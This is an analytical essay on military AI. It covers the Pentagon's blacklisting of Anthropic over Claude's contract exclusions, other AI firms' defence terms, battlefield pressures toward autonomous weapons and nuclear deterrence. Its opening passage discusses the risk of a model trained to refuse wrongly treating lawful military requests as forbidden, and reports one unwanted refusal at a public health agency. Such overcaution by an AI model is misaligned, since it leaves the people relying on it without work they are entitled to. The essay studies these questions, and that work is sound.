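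A model trained to refuse some requests could fail a commander even if nobody at the company intended it. If officers rely on the model to sort incoming missile tracks and it wrongly treats the request as forbidden, people may die. In Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas describes the danger as "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The public health agency's experience shows that unwanted refusals happen, although that case involved the commercial model. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic had tried to interfere with a military operation.

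The Pentagon's case for elected authority is strong against a company that wants to direct military operations, but much weaker against one that only declines to sell something. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supports the Pentagon's position, accepts this distinction. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful uses of it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which fits fairly well with what Thayer says a company may do.

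Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed more about principle than about how Claude would be used in practice. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes. If so, accepting the exclusions would have restricted the Pentagon little at first, but more if its plans changed. Anthropic was presumably worried about such a change.

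Michael has since described a wider disagreement, complaining in the CNBC interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His account does not match the court record, which shows that Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the two exclusions.

The two sides could also, in principle, have compromised on reliability. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it. The contract could have kept the weapons exclusion until a model passed an agreed test of target selection. The limit would have been in the contract, with no extra refusals trained into the model, so commanders would have known it in advance. But this would still have given a supplier some say over a lawful use, which Hegseth had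 ruled out.

### How other companies moved

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter protesting against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data-analysis company Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

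Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" applications. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. The change allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity.

By early 2026 the question was what terms the companies would accept for classified work. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to "all lawful uses" a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its agreement on the night of 27 February and said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These exclusions sounded much like the ones the Pentagon had just rejected.

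OpenAI's published wording was more permissive than Anthropic's. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit could relax too, whereas Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed the same. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety software, which might give it more technical influence than Anthropic had. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

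Some employees at the competing companies disapproved. In March a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, stressing that they were acting in a personal capacity. Lin's order mentions a similar brief in her case, in which 38 people who work on AI argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks. OpenAI kept its contract. The Google protest of 2018 had threatened a small contract at a company whose engineers could easily find other jobs. By 2026 the Pentagon had several willing suppliers, so employees at any one of them had less leverage over what it could buy.

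### What a refusal changes

If a competitor can immediately supply an equally good model on the terms the Pentagon wants, a refusal only changes which company supplies it. A refusal has a larger effect if the replacement takes time to install, performs worse or comes with some of the same limits. Anthropic's case provides some evidence of each.

Replacing Claude took months. Hegseth allowed six months for the transition, and according to Mondaq the Pentagon later set a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic. But the Pentagon could keep using Claude for permitted purposes in the meantime, so the delay mostly disrupted offices and contractors that had built Claude into their software. The delay did little to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could develop those with other companies' models.

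A company has more bargaining power when its model is better than its competitors' models, but only until one of them catches up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it, even though the Pentagon still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government evidently found it hard to do without a model that had no close equivalent.

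A public refusal may also influence the terms that other companies ask for. OpenAI announced limits on the same two subjects that Anthropic had made prominent, and might not have done so if the dispute had stayed private. OpenAI's limits were worded more loosely, however, so this indirect benefit would be modest.

The threat of government punishment discourages companies from refusing. Lin thought that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It could evidently bear some loss, since Adevărul reports that it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut in November. A start-up that sells mainly to the Pentagon could not, so companies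 that specialise in weapons are the least likely to refuse on principle.

Switching suppliers also does not make the technology safer. If Amodei is right that current language models cannot choose targets reliably, his competitors' models probably cannot either. A joint refusal by all the leading laboratories would be harder to get around, but each would gain business by breaking the agreement, and contractors could still adapt freely downloadable models. A rule that bound every supplier, or the Pentagon itself, would not have these weaknesses.

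Even if AI companies refused jointly, many autonomous weapons would be unaffected because they don't need a model like Claude. The Harpy relies on a radar-seeking sensor, and small drones can recognise vehicles with image-recognition software that runs on a cheap onboard chip. Large language models are more useful for planning attacks, sifting intelligence and coordinating many weapons at once, and Anthropic was willing to help with much of that work as long as a person decided whether to attack.

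## Why does combat push weapons towards acting without a human?

A person can control a weapon only with a working link to it and enough time to decide. Jamming can cut the link, and a fast missile may leave no time. Armed forces may also have more drones than trained pilots, and more possible targets than their analysts can check. In most documented cases, they have responded by automating part of an attack while a person still chose the target. A few weapons have chosen targets without a person, and competition between armed forces could make such weapons common.

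### Jamming and the last 500 metres

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target. Operators often lose the signal just before impact, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment quoted in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

The usual remedy is called target lock. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv in which a pilot steered a drone towards an old car moving along a dirt road. He selected the car and let go of the control stick when a red flash confirmed the lock. The onboard computer then tracked the car and flew the drone to it. This system, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, can steer the drone for the last 500 metres of a flight, but the pilot still chooses the target.

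Target lock seems to make strikes much more likely to succeed. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A mission that used to take eight or nine drones may now need one or two. These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers, who have a reason to be optimistic, and a strike may count as successful if the drone lands within a reasonable distance of the target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that The Fourth Law itself claims a smaller improvement, of two to five times.

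Even the bottom of that range would justify the cost of the company's module, which starts at $150. If a $1,000 drone hits its target 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $5,000. Adding a $150 module and doubling the hit rate lowers that to about $2,900.

Target lock doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot finds a target. Software that finds the target itself would still work, and Russia appears to have tried this in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Russian operators programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead and killed three civilians.

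The evidence for this case is unusually good because the drone had no antenna for reaching an operator, and investigators could read the unencrypted code on its Nvidia minicomputer, including the types of target it could recognise. The drone was an autonomous weapon because its software chose what to hit, although its operators had limited that choice to targets at the petrol station.

Some ways of countering jamming keep a human in control. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. The cable limits where the drone can fly, but the pilot stays in control until impact. Russian forces have also used networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Where these methods work, an army has less reason to let software choose targets.

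### Attacks too fast for a person

Missile defence gives people the least time to decide. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the sea until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in a little over 80 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in less than 30. In that time the crew has to recognise the threat and fire, and the defensive weapon has to reach the missile.

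The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, therefore has an automatic mode in which its software decides which radar tracks are threats and when to shoot. The crew makes its decision earlier, when it switches that mode on.

Future defences may leave even less time. The Cipher Brief quotes the Pentagon's Emil Michael on a space-based interceptor planned for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. He hoped it could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. The interceptor would spend part of those 90 seconds flying to its target, so a person would have very little time to approve the shot.

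This is the strongest of the four pressures, but it mainly applies to defence against fast objects. When an army attacks a supply truck, the pilot usually has the few seconds needed to look at it. That could change if autonomous drones started fighting each other. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms fighting at close quarters to leave people no time to think, which creates a danger that the conflict will escalate at machine speed.

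### More drones than pilots

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and a co-author argue in Foreign Affairs that a military unit's power now depends on how many skilled drone operators it has. Schmidt (2025) discloses that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. But a shortage of operators is plausible, since pilots take time to train and, as Kramer reports, have become prime targets.

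An army that takes soldiers off the front line still needs people to operate its machines. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones, and no infantry. CSIS notes that people still controlled the machines remotely. Target lock eases the shortage of operators a little, because soldiers can learn to use an automated drone in as little as 30 minutes to a day, but each soldier may still be able to fly only one drone at a time.

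A swarm would let one person direct many drones. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes a Ukrainian attack in which software coordinated three drones and decided when and how they struck. Soldiers apparently still picked the target. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, with software that could plan new flight paths when the drones were jammed. Nobody has independently verified the demonstration, and planning a path is a much smaller step than choosing whom to attack.

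Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) mentions a planned Ukrainian battery of 64 interceptor drones that would involve a person only at the last step. If all 64 found a target within the same minute, that person would have less than a second for each. The interceptors would presumably target other drones, so a hurried approval would be less dangerous than in an attack on people.

### More targets than analysts

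Software can also produce targets faster than people can examine them. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new AI system had once produced 100 in a day. During the war that began that October, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on two Israeli systems that proposed and ranked targets for people to approve. One, the Gospel, mainly suggested buildings, and the other, Lavender, suggested individuals.

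According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. One officer would need about five working weeks to check 37,000 names at that speed, and about 18 years at an hour per name. An army that wants to attack everyone on such a list quickly has to hire many more analysts or check each name less carefully.

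Israel's military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The +972 report relied on anonymous intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. On either account, a person made the final decision and neither system was an autonomous weapon. But if the 20-second figure is right, the software had more influence than the officer over who was attacked.

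American use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran is harder to assess. The Pentagon used Claude, but this doesn't establish which targets software proposed or how closely officers checked them. Michael told senators in May that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons needed updating, partly because of "the lessons we learned in Iran". His example was the need for machines that could search for mines in the Strait of Hormuz by themselves. Finding mines is dangerous for crews, and a shortage of analysts isn't the main difficulty.

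At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst warned that the Pentagon was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than its policy was designed to handle. If one program proposes a target and another guides the weapon, approving the target is the only human decision left in the attack. Analysts who are falling behind will be under pressure to make that decision quickly.

### How one side's automation forces the other's

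Altmann and Sauer argue that the advantages of autonomous weapons, above all their speed, lead to an arms race. If a leading military power fields autonomous weapons, its rivals will want to follow, and many of them will be able to, because civilian industry already makes most of the parts and rivals can copy or steal the software. States may not wait for proof that a rival has such weapons, because each can see only some of the other's progress.

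In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, "we've lost". Azhnyuk sells this technology, but he also has an obvious reason to fear a Russian advantage.

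A simple game shows how two sides can end up automating even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Each side chooses to restrain itself or automate fully. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the side that receives it.

| | Side B restrains itself | Side B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Side A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

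Whatever B does, A does better by automating. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B automates. B faces the same choice, so both automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the machines are unreliable, a side that automates alone wastes weapons on false targets and kills some of its own soldiers, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2. A now does better to show restraint when B does, because it gets 3 instead of 2, but it should still automate if B automates. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

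Trust determines which of the two outcomes follows. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint gives A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while automation gives it 2 whatever B does. A should therefore restrain itself if *p* is above one half.

More reliable machines raise that threshold. If the payoff for automating alone rises from 2 to 2.5, *p* has to be above two thirds. Once the payoff reaches 3, restraint is no longer the better choice at any level of trust. Reliability therefore determines which game the two sides are playing, and if they hold back only because their software is bad, they may stop doing so when it improves. Trust is also hard to establish, since a drone that needs human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

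The game leaves out two things that favour restraint. Unreliable machines might also make mutual automation worse, and if its payoff fell below 1 for each side, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Armies can also automate only part of an attack. Near the front, target lock already provides much of the benefit of a fully autonomous drone, so letting the software choose targets as well may add fairly little. The gain is larger where no radio link can reach.

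### Why commanders keep people involved

Commanders need to know what a weapon will do, especially when their own soldiers are nearby. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that an error by a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could turn it against friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable from a military standpoint.

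Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armies a reason to keep a person involved in the decision to fire. But human approval adds little protection when the person has only seconds and no information except the machine's own classification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen.

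Testing is another obstacle, because serious mistakes may be unacceptable even when they are rare. If a drone attacks no wrong targets in 300 realistic trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Test results also go out of date, because target-recognition software, as CSIS notes, needs continual updates as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, and a major update may introduce new errors.

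An army at war may decide not to wait for thorough tests. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested whether drones could lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. That is a useful test of guidance when a person picks the target, but an autonomous weapon would also have to show that it won't attack the wrong things, such as an ambulance or one of Ukraine's own vehicles.

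The fear of friendly fire restrains commanders least when they attack far behind enemy lines, where a radio link is also harder to maintain. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front, so a mistake by the drone endangered Ukrainian civilians and was very unlikely to kill Russian soldiers. Military self-interest therefore protects such civilians much less than it protects an army's own troops.

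### How common is full autonomy?

The best current evidence suggests that attack drones rarely choose their own targets. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), campaigners at United Nations talks in November 2026 said that armed forces had already used drones able to strike independently in select cases, but had not rolled them out widely. The campaigners were arguing for a treaty and had little reason to understate the problem, so their account is credible. It covers armed drones, not automatic missile defences.

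Estimates from the war in Ukraine are consistent with the campaigners' view. Nobody has reliable counts, but drones with any autonomous functions seem to make up a small percentage of those in use (McAuliffe, 2026, *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Their use is growing quickly. The defence ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January, but also said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

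The known exceptions include a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024. Small Wars Journal reports that a manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they found, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The software chose whom to attack within an area that people had selected. According to AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company's owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said the drones had no video feed or other connection and that his company had not repeated the trial. The account depends largely on his word. Such a weapon is of limited use because a commander can release it only where there is nobody he wants to spare.

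Russia's V2U drone can select targets by itself, according to McAuliffe. Ukrainian intelligence says it contains the same type of Nvidia computer as the drone in Zaporizhzhia. The V2U's ability to select targets is not evidence of how often its operators let it do so.

The largest uncertainty is whether the Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes, can attack without a person confirming the target. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Zhluktenko says that people play a significant part in choosing the target in every system now deployed, and that the Hornet has a Starlink satellite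 terminal connecting it to its operator. Both could be right if the software finds a truck and a person then confirms it as a target. If the Hornet can attack without that confirmation, autonomous attacks are probably much more common than the few documented cases suggest.

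## How could nuclear deterrence limit a war fought with autonomous weapons?

Nuclear deterrence could limit a war fought with autonomous weapons by making total victory too dangerous to pursue. Suppose country A's drones defeat country B's army within weeks, but B still has missile submarines at sea. A can occupy a border province or sink B's surface fleet, but if its machines advance on B's capital, B's leaders may decide they have nothing left to lose and destroy A's cities. B also has a reason to hold back, because A would retaliate for a nuclear attack. Both governments therefore do better if the fighting stays limited, however good A's drones are. This is the strongest case for claim 1, that nuclear MAD limits any war in which states use autonomous weapons.

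### What better machines can and cannot win

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, apply this reasoning to an extreme case in which only one country has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That country could deploy millions of combat drones, each flown with the skill of a fighter ace, and could probably beat any other country in a conventional war. Goldstein and Salib argue that it still would not "rule the world" as long as its rivals could answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. Those rivals would not need advanced AI, because nuclear missiles can work with 1950s technology.

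Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace similarly argue, in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, that disputes between nuclear states depend less on which side is stronger than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the issue and will run a higher risk over it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States can put only limited pressure on Russia because Russian leaders can raise the risk of a nuclear war or accident over the issues that matter most to them. Even a modest risk may be enough to deter the United States, so Russian leaders don't have to convince anyone that they would deliberately start a nuclear war.

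The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a state's own territory and government much better than it protects anything further away. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify risking Russian retaliation. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The side with better drones could expect to win disputes like these, and might start more of them. Nuclear deterrence could then keep great powers from being conquered while leaving smaller countries exposed to war.

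B might consider firing a single nuclear weapon as a warning. According to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Soviet leaders who detected a limited American nuclear strike during the Cold War might have mistaken it for the start of a general war and launched their own weapons before they could be destroyed. The same danger would discourage B from using nuclear weapons early, while it still had something to save.

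Strategists disagree about how many of B's weapons have to survive to deter A. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think the United States would gain little by destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate it. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. The academic view implies that A's ambitions stay limited until B has almost nothing left, while the other view implies that the limit weakens gradually as more of B's weapons become vulnerable. Better technology can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much loss a government would accept, which Bundy and Brown also disagreed about during the Cold War.

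### What has to be true for the limit to hold

The argument depends on six conditions, and only one of them is mainly about weapons.

- Enough of the defender's nuclear forces must survive an attack to retaliate.
- The defender must be able to identify the attacker.
- The attacker's leaders must value their own survival and their country's more than anything they could win.
- Each side must know roughly which attacks the other would answer with nuclear weapons. These thresholds are often called red lines.
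- Leaders must control their own forces well enough to keep an attack limited and to stop it.
- Leaders must have time to find out what has happened and decide what to do.

If any one of these fails, the limit could fail too. If B's submarines survive but B can't tell who attacked it, it doesn't know whom to threaten. If A's leaders want to stop at the border but their forces continue, B has to respond to what those forces do. Red lines are a partial exception, because some vagueness can help. An attacker that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it, but may also cross it by mistake.

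### Why a small attack can pay when a large one does not

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much protection a nuclear threat provides. The attacker gains 10 if the war stays limited and loses 1,000 if it goes nuclear. If *p* is the probability of nuclear war, the expected value of the attack is 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which equals 10 − 1,010*p*. The attacker can expect to gain only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 percent.

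The defender's threat therefore doesn't have to be very credible. If an advance on the defender's capital carried only a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the attacker would still lose about 40 on average.

A smaller attack, such as a drone strike on a remote base, might gain the attacker 1 and carry a 0.01 percent chance of nuclear war. Its expected value is 1 × 0.9999 − 1,000 × 0.0001, or about +0.9, so the attacker would expect to benefit. Nuclear war would still mean a loss of 1,000, but this attack is much less likely to cause it.

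An attacker can do better with many small strikes than with one large attack. A hundred such strikes carry a combined risk of about 1 percent and gain almost 90 on average, while a single large attack with the same risk gains roughly nothing. The combined risk grows if the attacker continues, reaching almost 10 percent after 1,000 strikes, even though each strike looked worthwhile when the attacker ordered it.

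Autonomous weapons can make more of these small attacks worthwhile. Suppose an attacker using crewed aircraft would lose lives that it values at 2. The strike's expected value is then about −1.1, so the attacker does not attack. If drones can do the same job and the attacker values their loss at only 0.1, the expected value rises to +0.8. Fear of losing pilots was preventing this attack, and the nuclear threat is too weak to prevent it alone.

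The result also depends on how leaders see the alternatives. A dictator who expects to die if his government falls may consider a nuclear war only 30 worse than doing nothing. He would accept the larger attack at any risk of nuclear war below 10/40, or 25 percent. Leaders can also misjudge the risk, and they have almost no experience to correct their estimate of a very small probability. If the true chance of nuclear war from the small strike were 0.2 percent, the attacker would still expect to gain but would lose about 1 on average.

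### The stability-instability paradox

According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (2010), the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart observed in 1954 that the new hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that Soviet leaders probably saw "a range of minor ventures" they could undertake without punishment. Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in 1984, when he argued that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

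Snyder was less certain about the paradox than later writers suggest. In 1965 he described it as a point that others often made and added that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Fear of nuclear war may discourage small wars as well as large ones, because a small war can grow into a large one. In the calculation above, the small strike is no longer worthwhile once its chance of causing nuclear war passes about 0.1 percent.

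Kroenig and Trager (2015) model the paradox mathematically in a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In their model, two states disagree over how to divide something, such as territory. Either can start a conventional war, after which both decide at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear attack. If State 1 could destroy most of State 2's nuclear weapons by striking first, both states, including the weaker one, would have a reason to launch early. Both expect a conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If both have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike, neither gains by launching first, and a sufficiently dissatisfied state can start a conventional war without expecting it to turn nuclear.

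The model also has a solution in which both sides expect every conventional war to go nuclear and therefore never fight. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear states have had many small conflicts. Their choice is reasonable, but it means the mathematics alone doesn't prove the paradox.

They also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, which had 46 militarised disputes. Moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a dispute. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because disputes include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and the simplest measure counts a pair as stable if each state can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, which falls short of a secure second-strike capability. The United States and the Soviet Union could do this for most of the period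 and were also each other's main rivals, so the statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of stability from the effect of rivalry.

Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that the paradox can reverse when nuclear war starts by accident rather than by choice. If heavier fighting makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, the stronger side may hold back its best forces. A weaker side that expects this has more reason to start a conflict, so a less stable nuclear balance can produce more conventional wars. Kroenig and Trager consider this the exception, but it could become more common if states rely on weapons their leaders cannot fully control.

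Many analysts think the paradox operates today or soon will. NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, lists the rivalries they usually mention: NATO and Russia, the United States and China, the American-South Korean alliance and North Korea, and India and Pakistan. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in the *Introduction* to a set of essays on new military technology, suggest that drones, cyberweapons and precise long-range missiles give states more ways to do serious damage without provoking nuclear retaliation. If they are right, autonomous weapons will let an attacker gain more without crossing the nuclear threshold, which would make smaller wars more tempting while all-out war remained unlikely.

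### Secure forces and the temptation to automate

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces dangerously.

He argues that AI could make conventional war so fast that leaders fear an enemy will kill them, or cut their communications, before they can order retaliation. A state with undetectable submarines can wait, because it can retaliate however quickly the attack comes. A state that might lose its whole arsenal in the first hour can't safely wait, so it may decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It may also give commanders advance permission to fire, or let software make more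 of the decision. Each of these steps makes retaliation more certain, but leaves less chance to catch a false alarm.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview about his article, Horowitz tells listeners to worry much more about North Korea than about the United States. The article also mentions Pakistan. Russia has a much larger arsenal than either country but has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Horowitz thinks this interest could come from Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which would make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

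The type of government may matter too. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and software could reduce the number of people who have to obey a launch order. An autocrat might therefore automate even if his nuclear forces were secure.

Horowitz concedes in the interview that perhaps only the United States has a reliable second strike. Russia and China have worried for decades that an American attack could destroy their leadership. If advanced AI made American conventional forces much faster and more accurate, almost every other nuclear state might be tempted to delegate launch authority, which would make his theory much less reassuring even if it is correct.

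The theory also deals mainly with nuclear forces, not ordinary drones. A government that trusts its submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack has no strong reason to keep a person in control of every drone at the front. If the stability-instability paradox holds, such a government may feel safer starting a drone war. A secure second-strike capability could therefore make automated nuclear launch less likely while making automated conventional war more likely.

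### Trusting a new technology too much, then too little

Horowitz expects the danger to change over time, because people often trust a new technology too much at first and too little later. Automation bias is most likely early on, when enthusiasm for the technology exceeds its performance. If a program correctly classifies 80 percent of radar signals but its users treat it as 95 percent accurate, they expect five mistakes in every 100 signals and get 20. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not flagged and followed its bad advice even when perfectly reliable indicators contradicted it.

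Disappointment then produces what Horowitz calls a trust gap, in which the technology improves but people hesitate to rely on it. Early in the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders that already worked well. In a nuclear crisis, too little trust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly recognised a false alarm. Experience eventually brings people's expectations closer to the technology's real performance, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

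The danger is greatest when a government is enthusiastic enough to deploy a system with serious unsolved faults. Training can help, but a short introductory course could leave an officer more overconfident than no course at all. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately.

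Horowitz presents the cycle as a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of inflated expectations. An accident might cause an armed force to abandon a useful system. A little distrust of missile-warning software could be sensible. Because software updates can introduce new errors, armed forces may have to adjust how much they trust a system repeatedly.

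### Why the dangers may be exaggerated

Horowitz doubts that governments will be careless with the weapons they guard most closely, as many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume, because armed forces want their weapons to work and test them before using them. Leaders also want to keep control and a way out of a crisis, and they would lose both by handing a nuclear decision to software. He told Texas National Security Review that this desire for control seems to have prevailed so far, though he expects it to be very hard to verify what states do.

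AI might also make some mistakes less likely. Software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think, and tired human operators make mistakes too. States with nuclear weapons already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so even a rapid defeat by autonomous weapons would not necessarily cause nuclear deterrence to fail.

These arguments are fairly persuasive for nuclear launch, where caution has few drawbacks on an ordinary day and a mistake could destroy the country. They are weaker for front-line weapons, because an army losing ground every week has a strong reason to deploy an imperfect drone now. A Ukrainian manufacturer has already sent quadcopters to attack whatever they found. The war might therefore become highly automated even if every government kept people in charge of its nuclear weapons.

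Horowitz thinks the evidence can hardly support even a modest conclusion about AI's effect on strategic stability, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is too new. He also accepts that many small uses of AI, each fairly reliable, might interact in ways that nobody can yet describe or measure. His account is best read as a prediction about which governments will be tempted to take risks.

### Which conditions autonomy puts in doubt

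Autonomous weapons have the least effect on whether leaders value survival. A president who fears the destruction of his country will fear it whether or not the invading tanks have crews.

It is less certain that nuclear forces would survive an attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could undermine MAD. Edward Geist, as summarised in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks AI may help states deceive an attacker who is looking for their weapons. Autonomous drones could help the attacker by searching for missile launchers, or the defender by acting as decoys.

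Identifying the attacker is easy when two armies are openly at war, but harder after a small, sudden attack that several countries could have carried out. A drone has no crew to capture, and an attacker can build one from parts that anyone can buy. The defender may still learn a good deal from the wreckage, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, but perhaps only after its leaders have had to respond.

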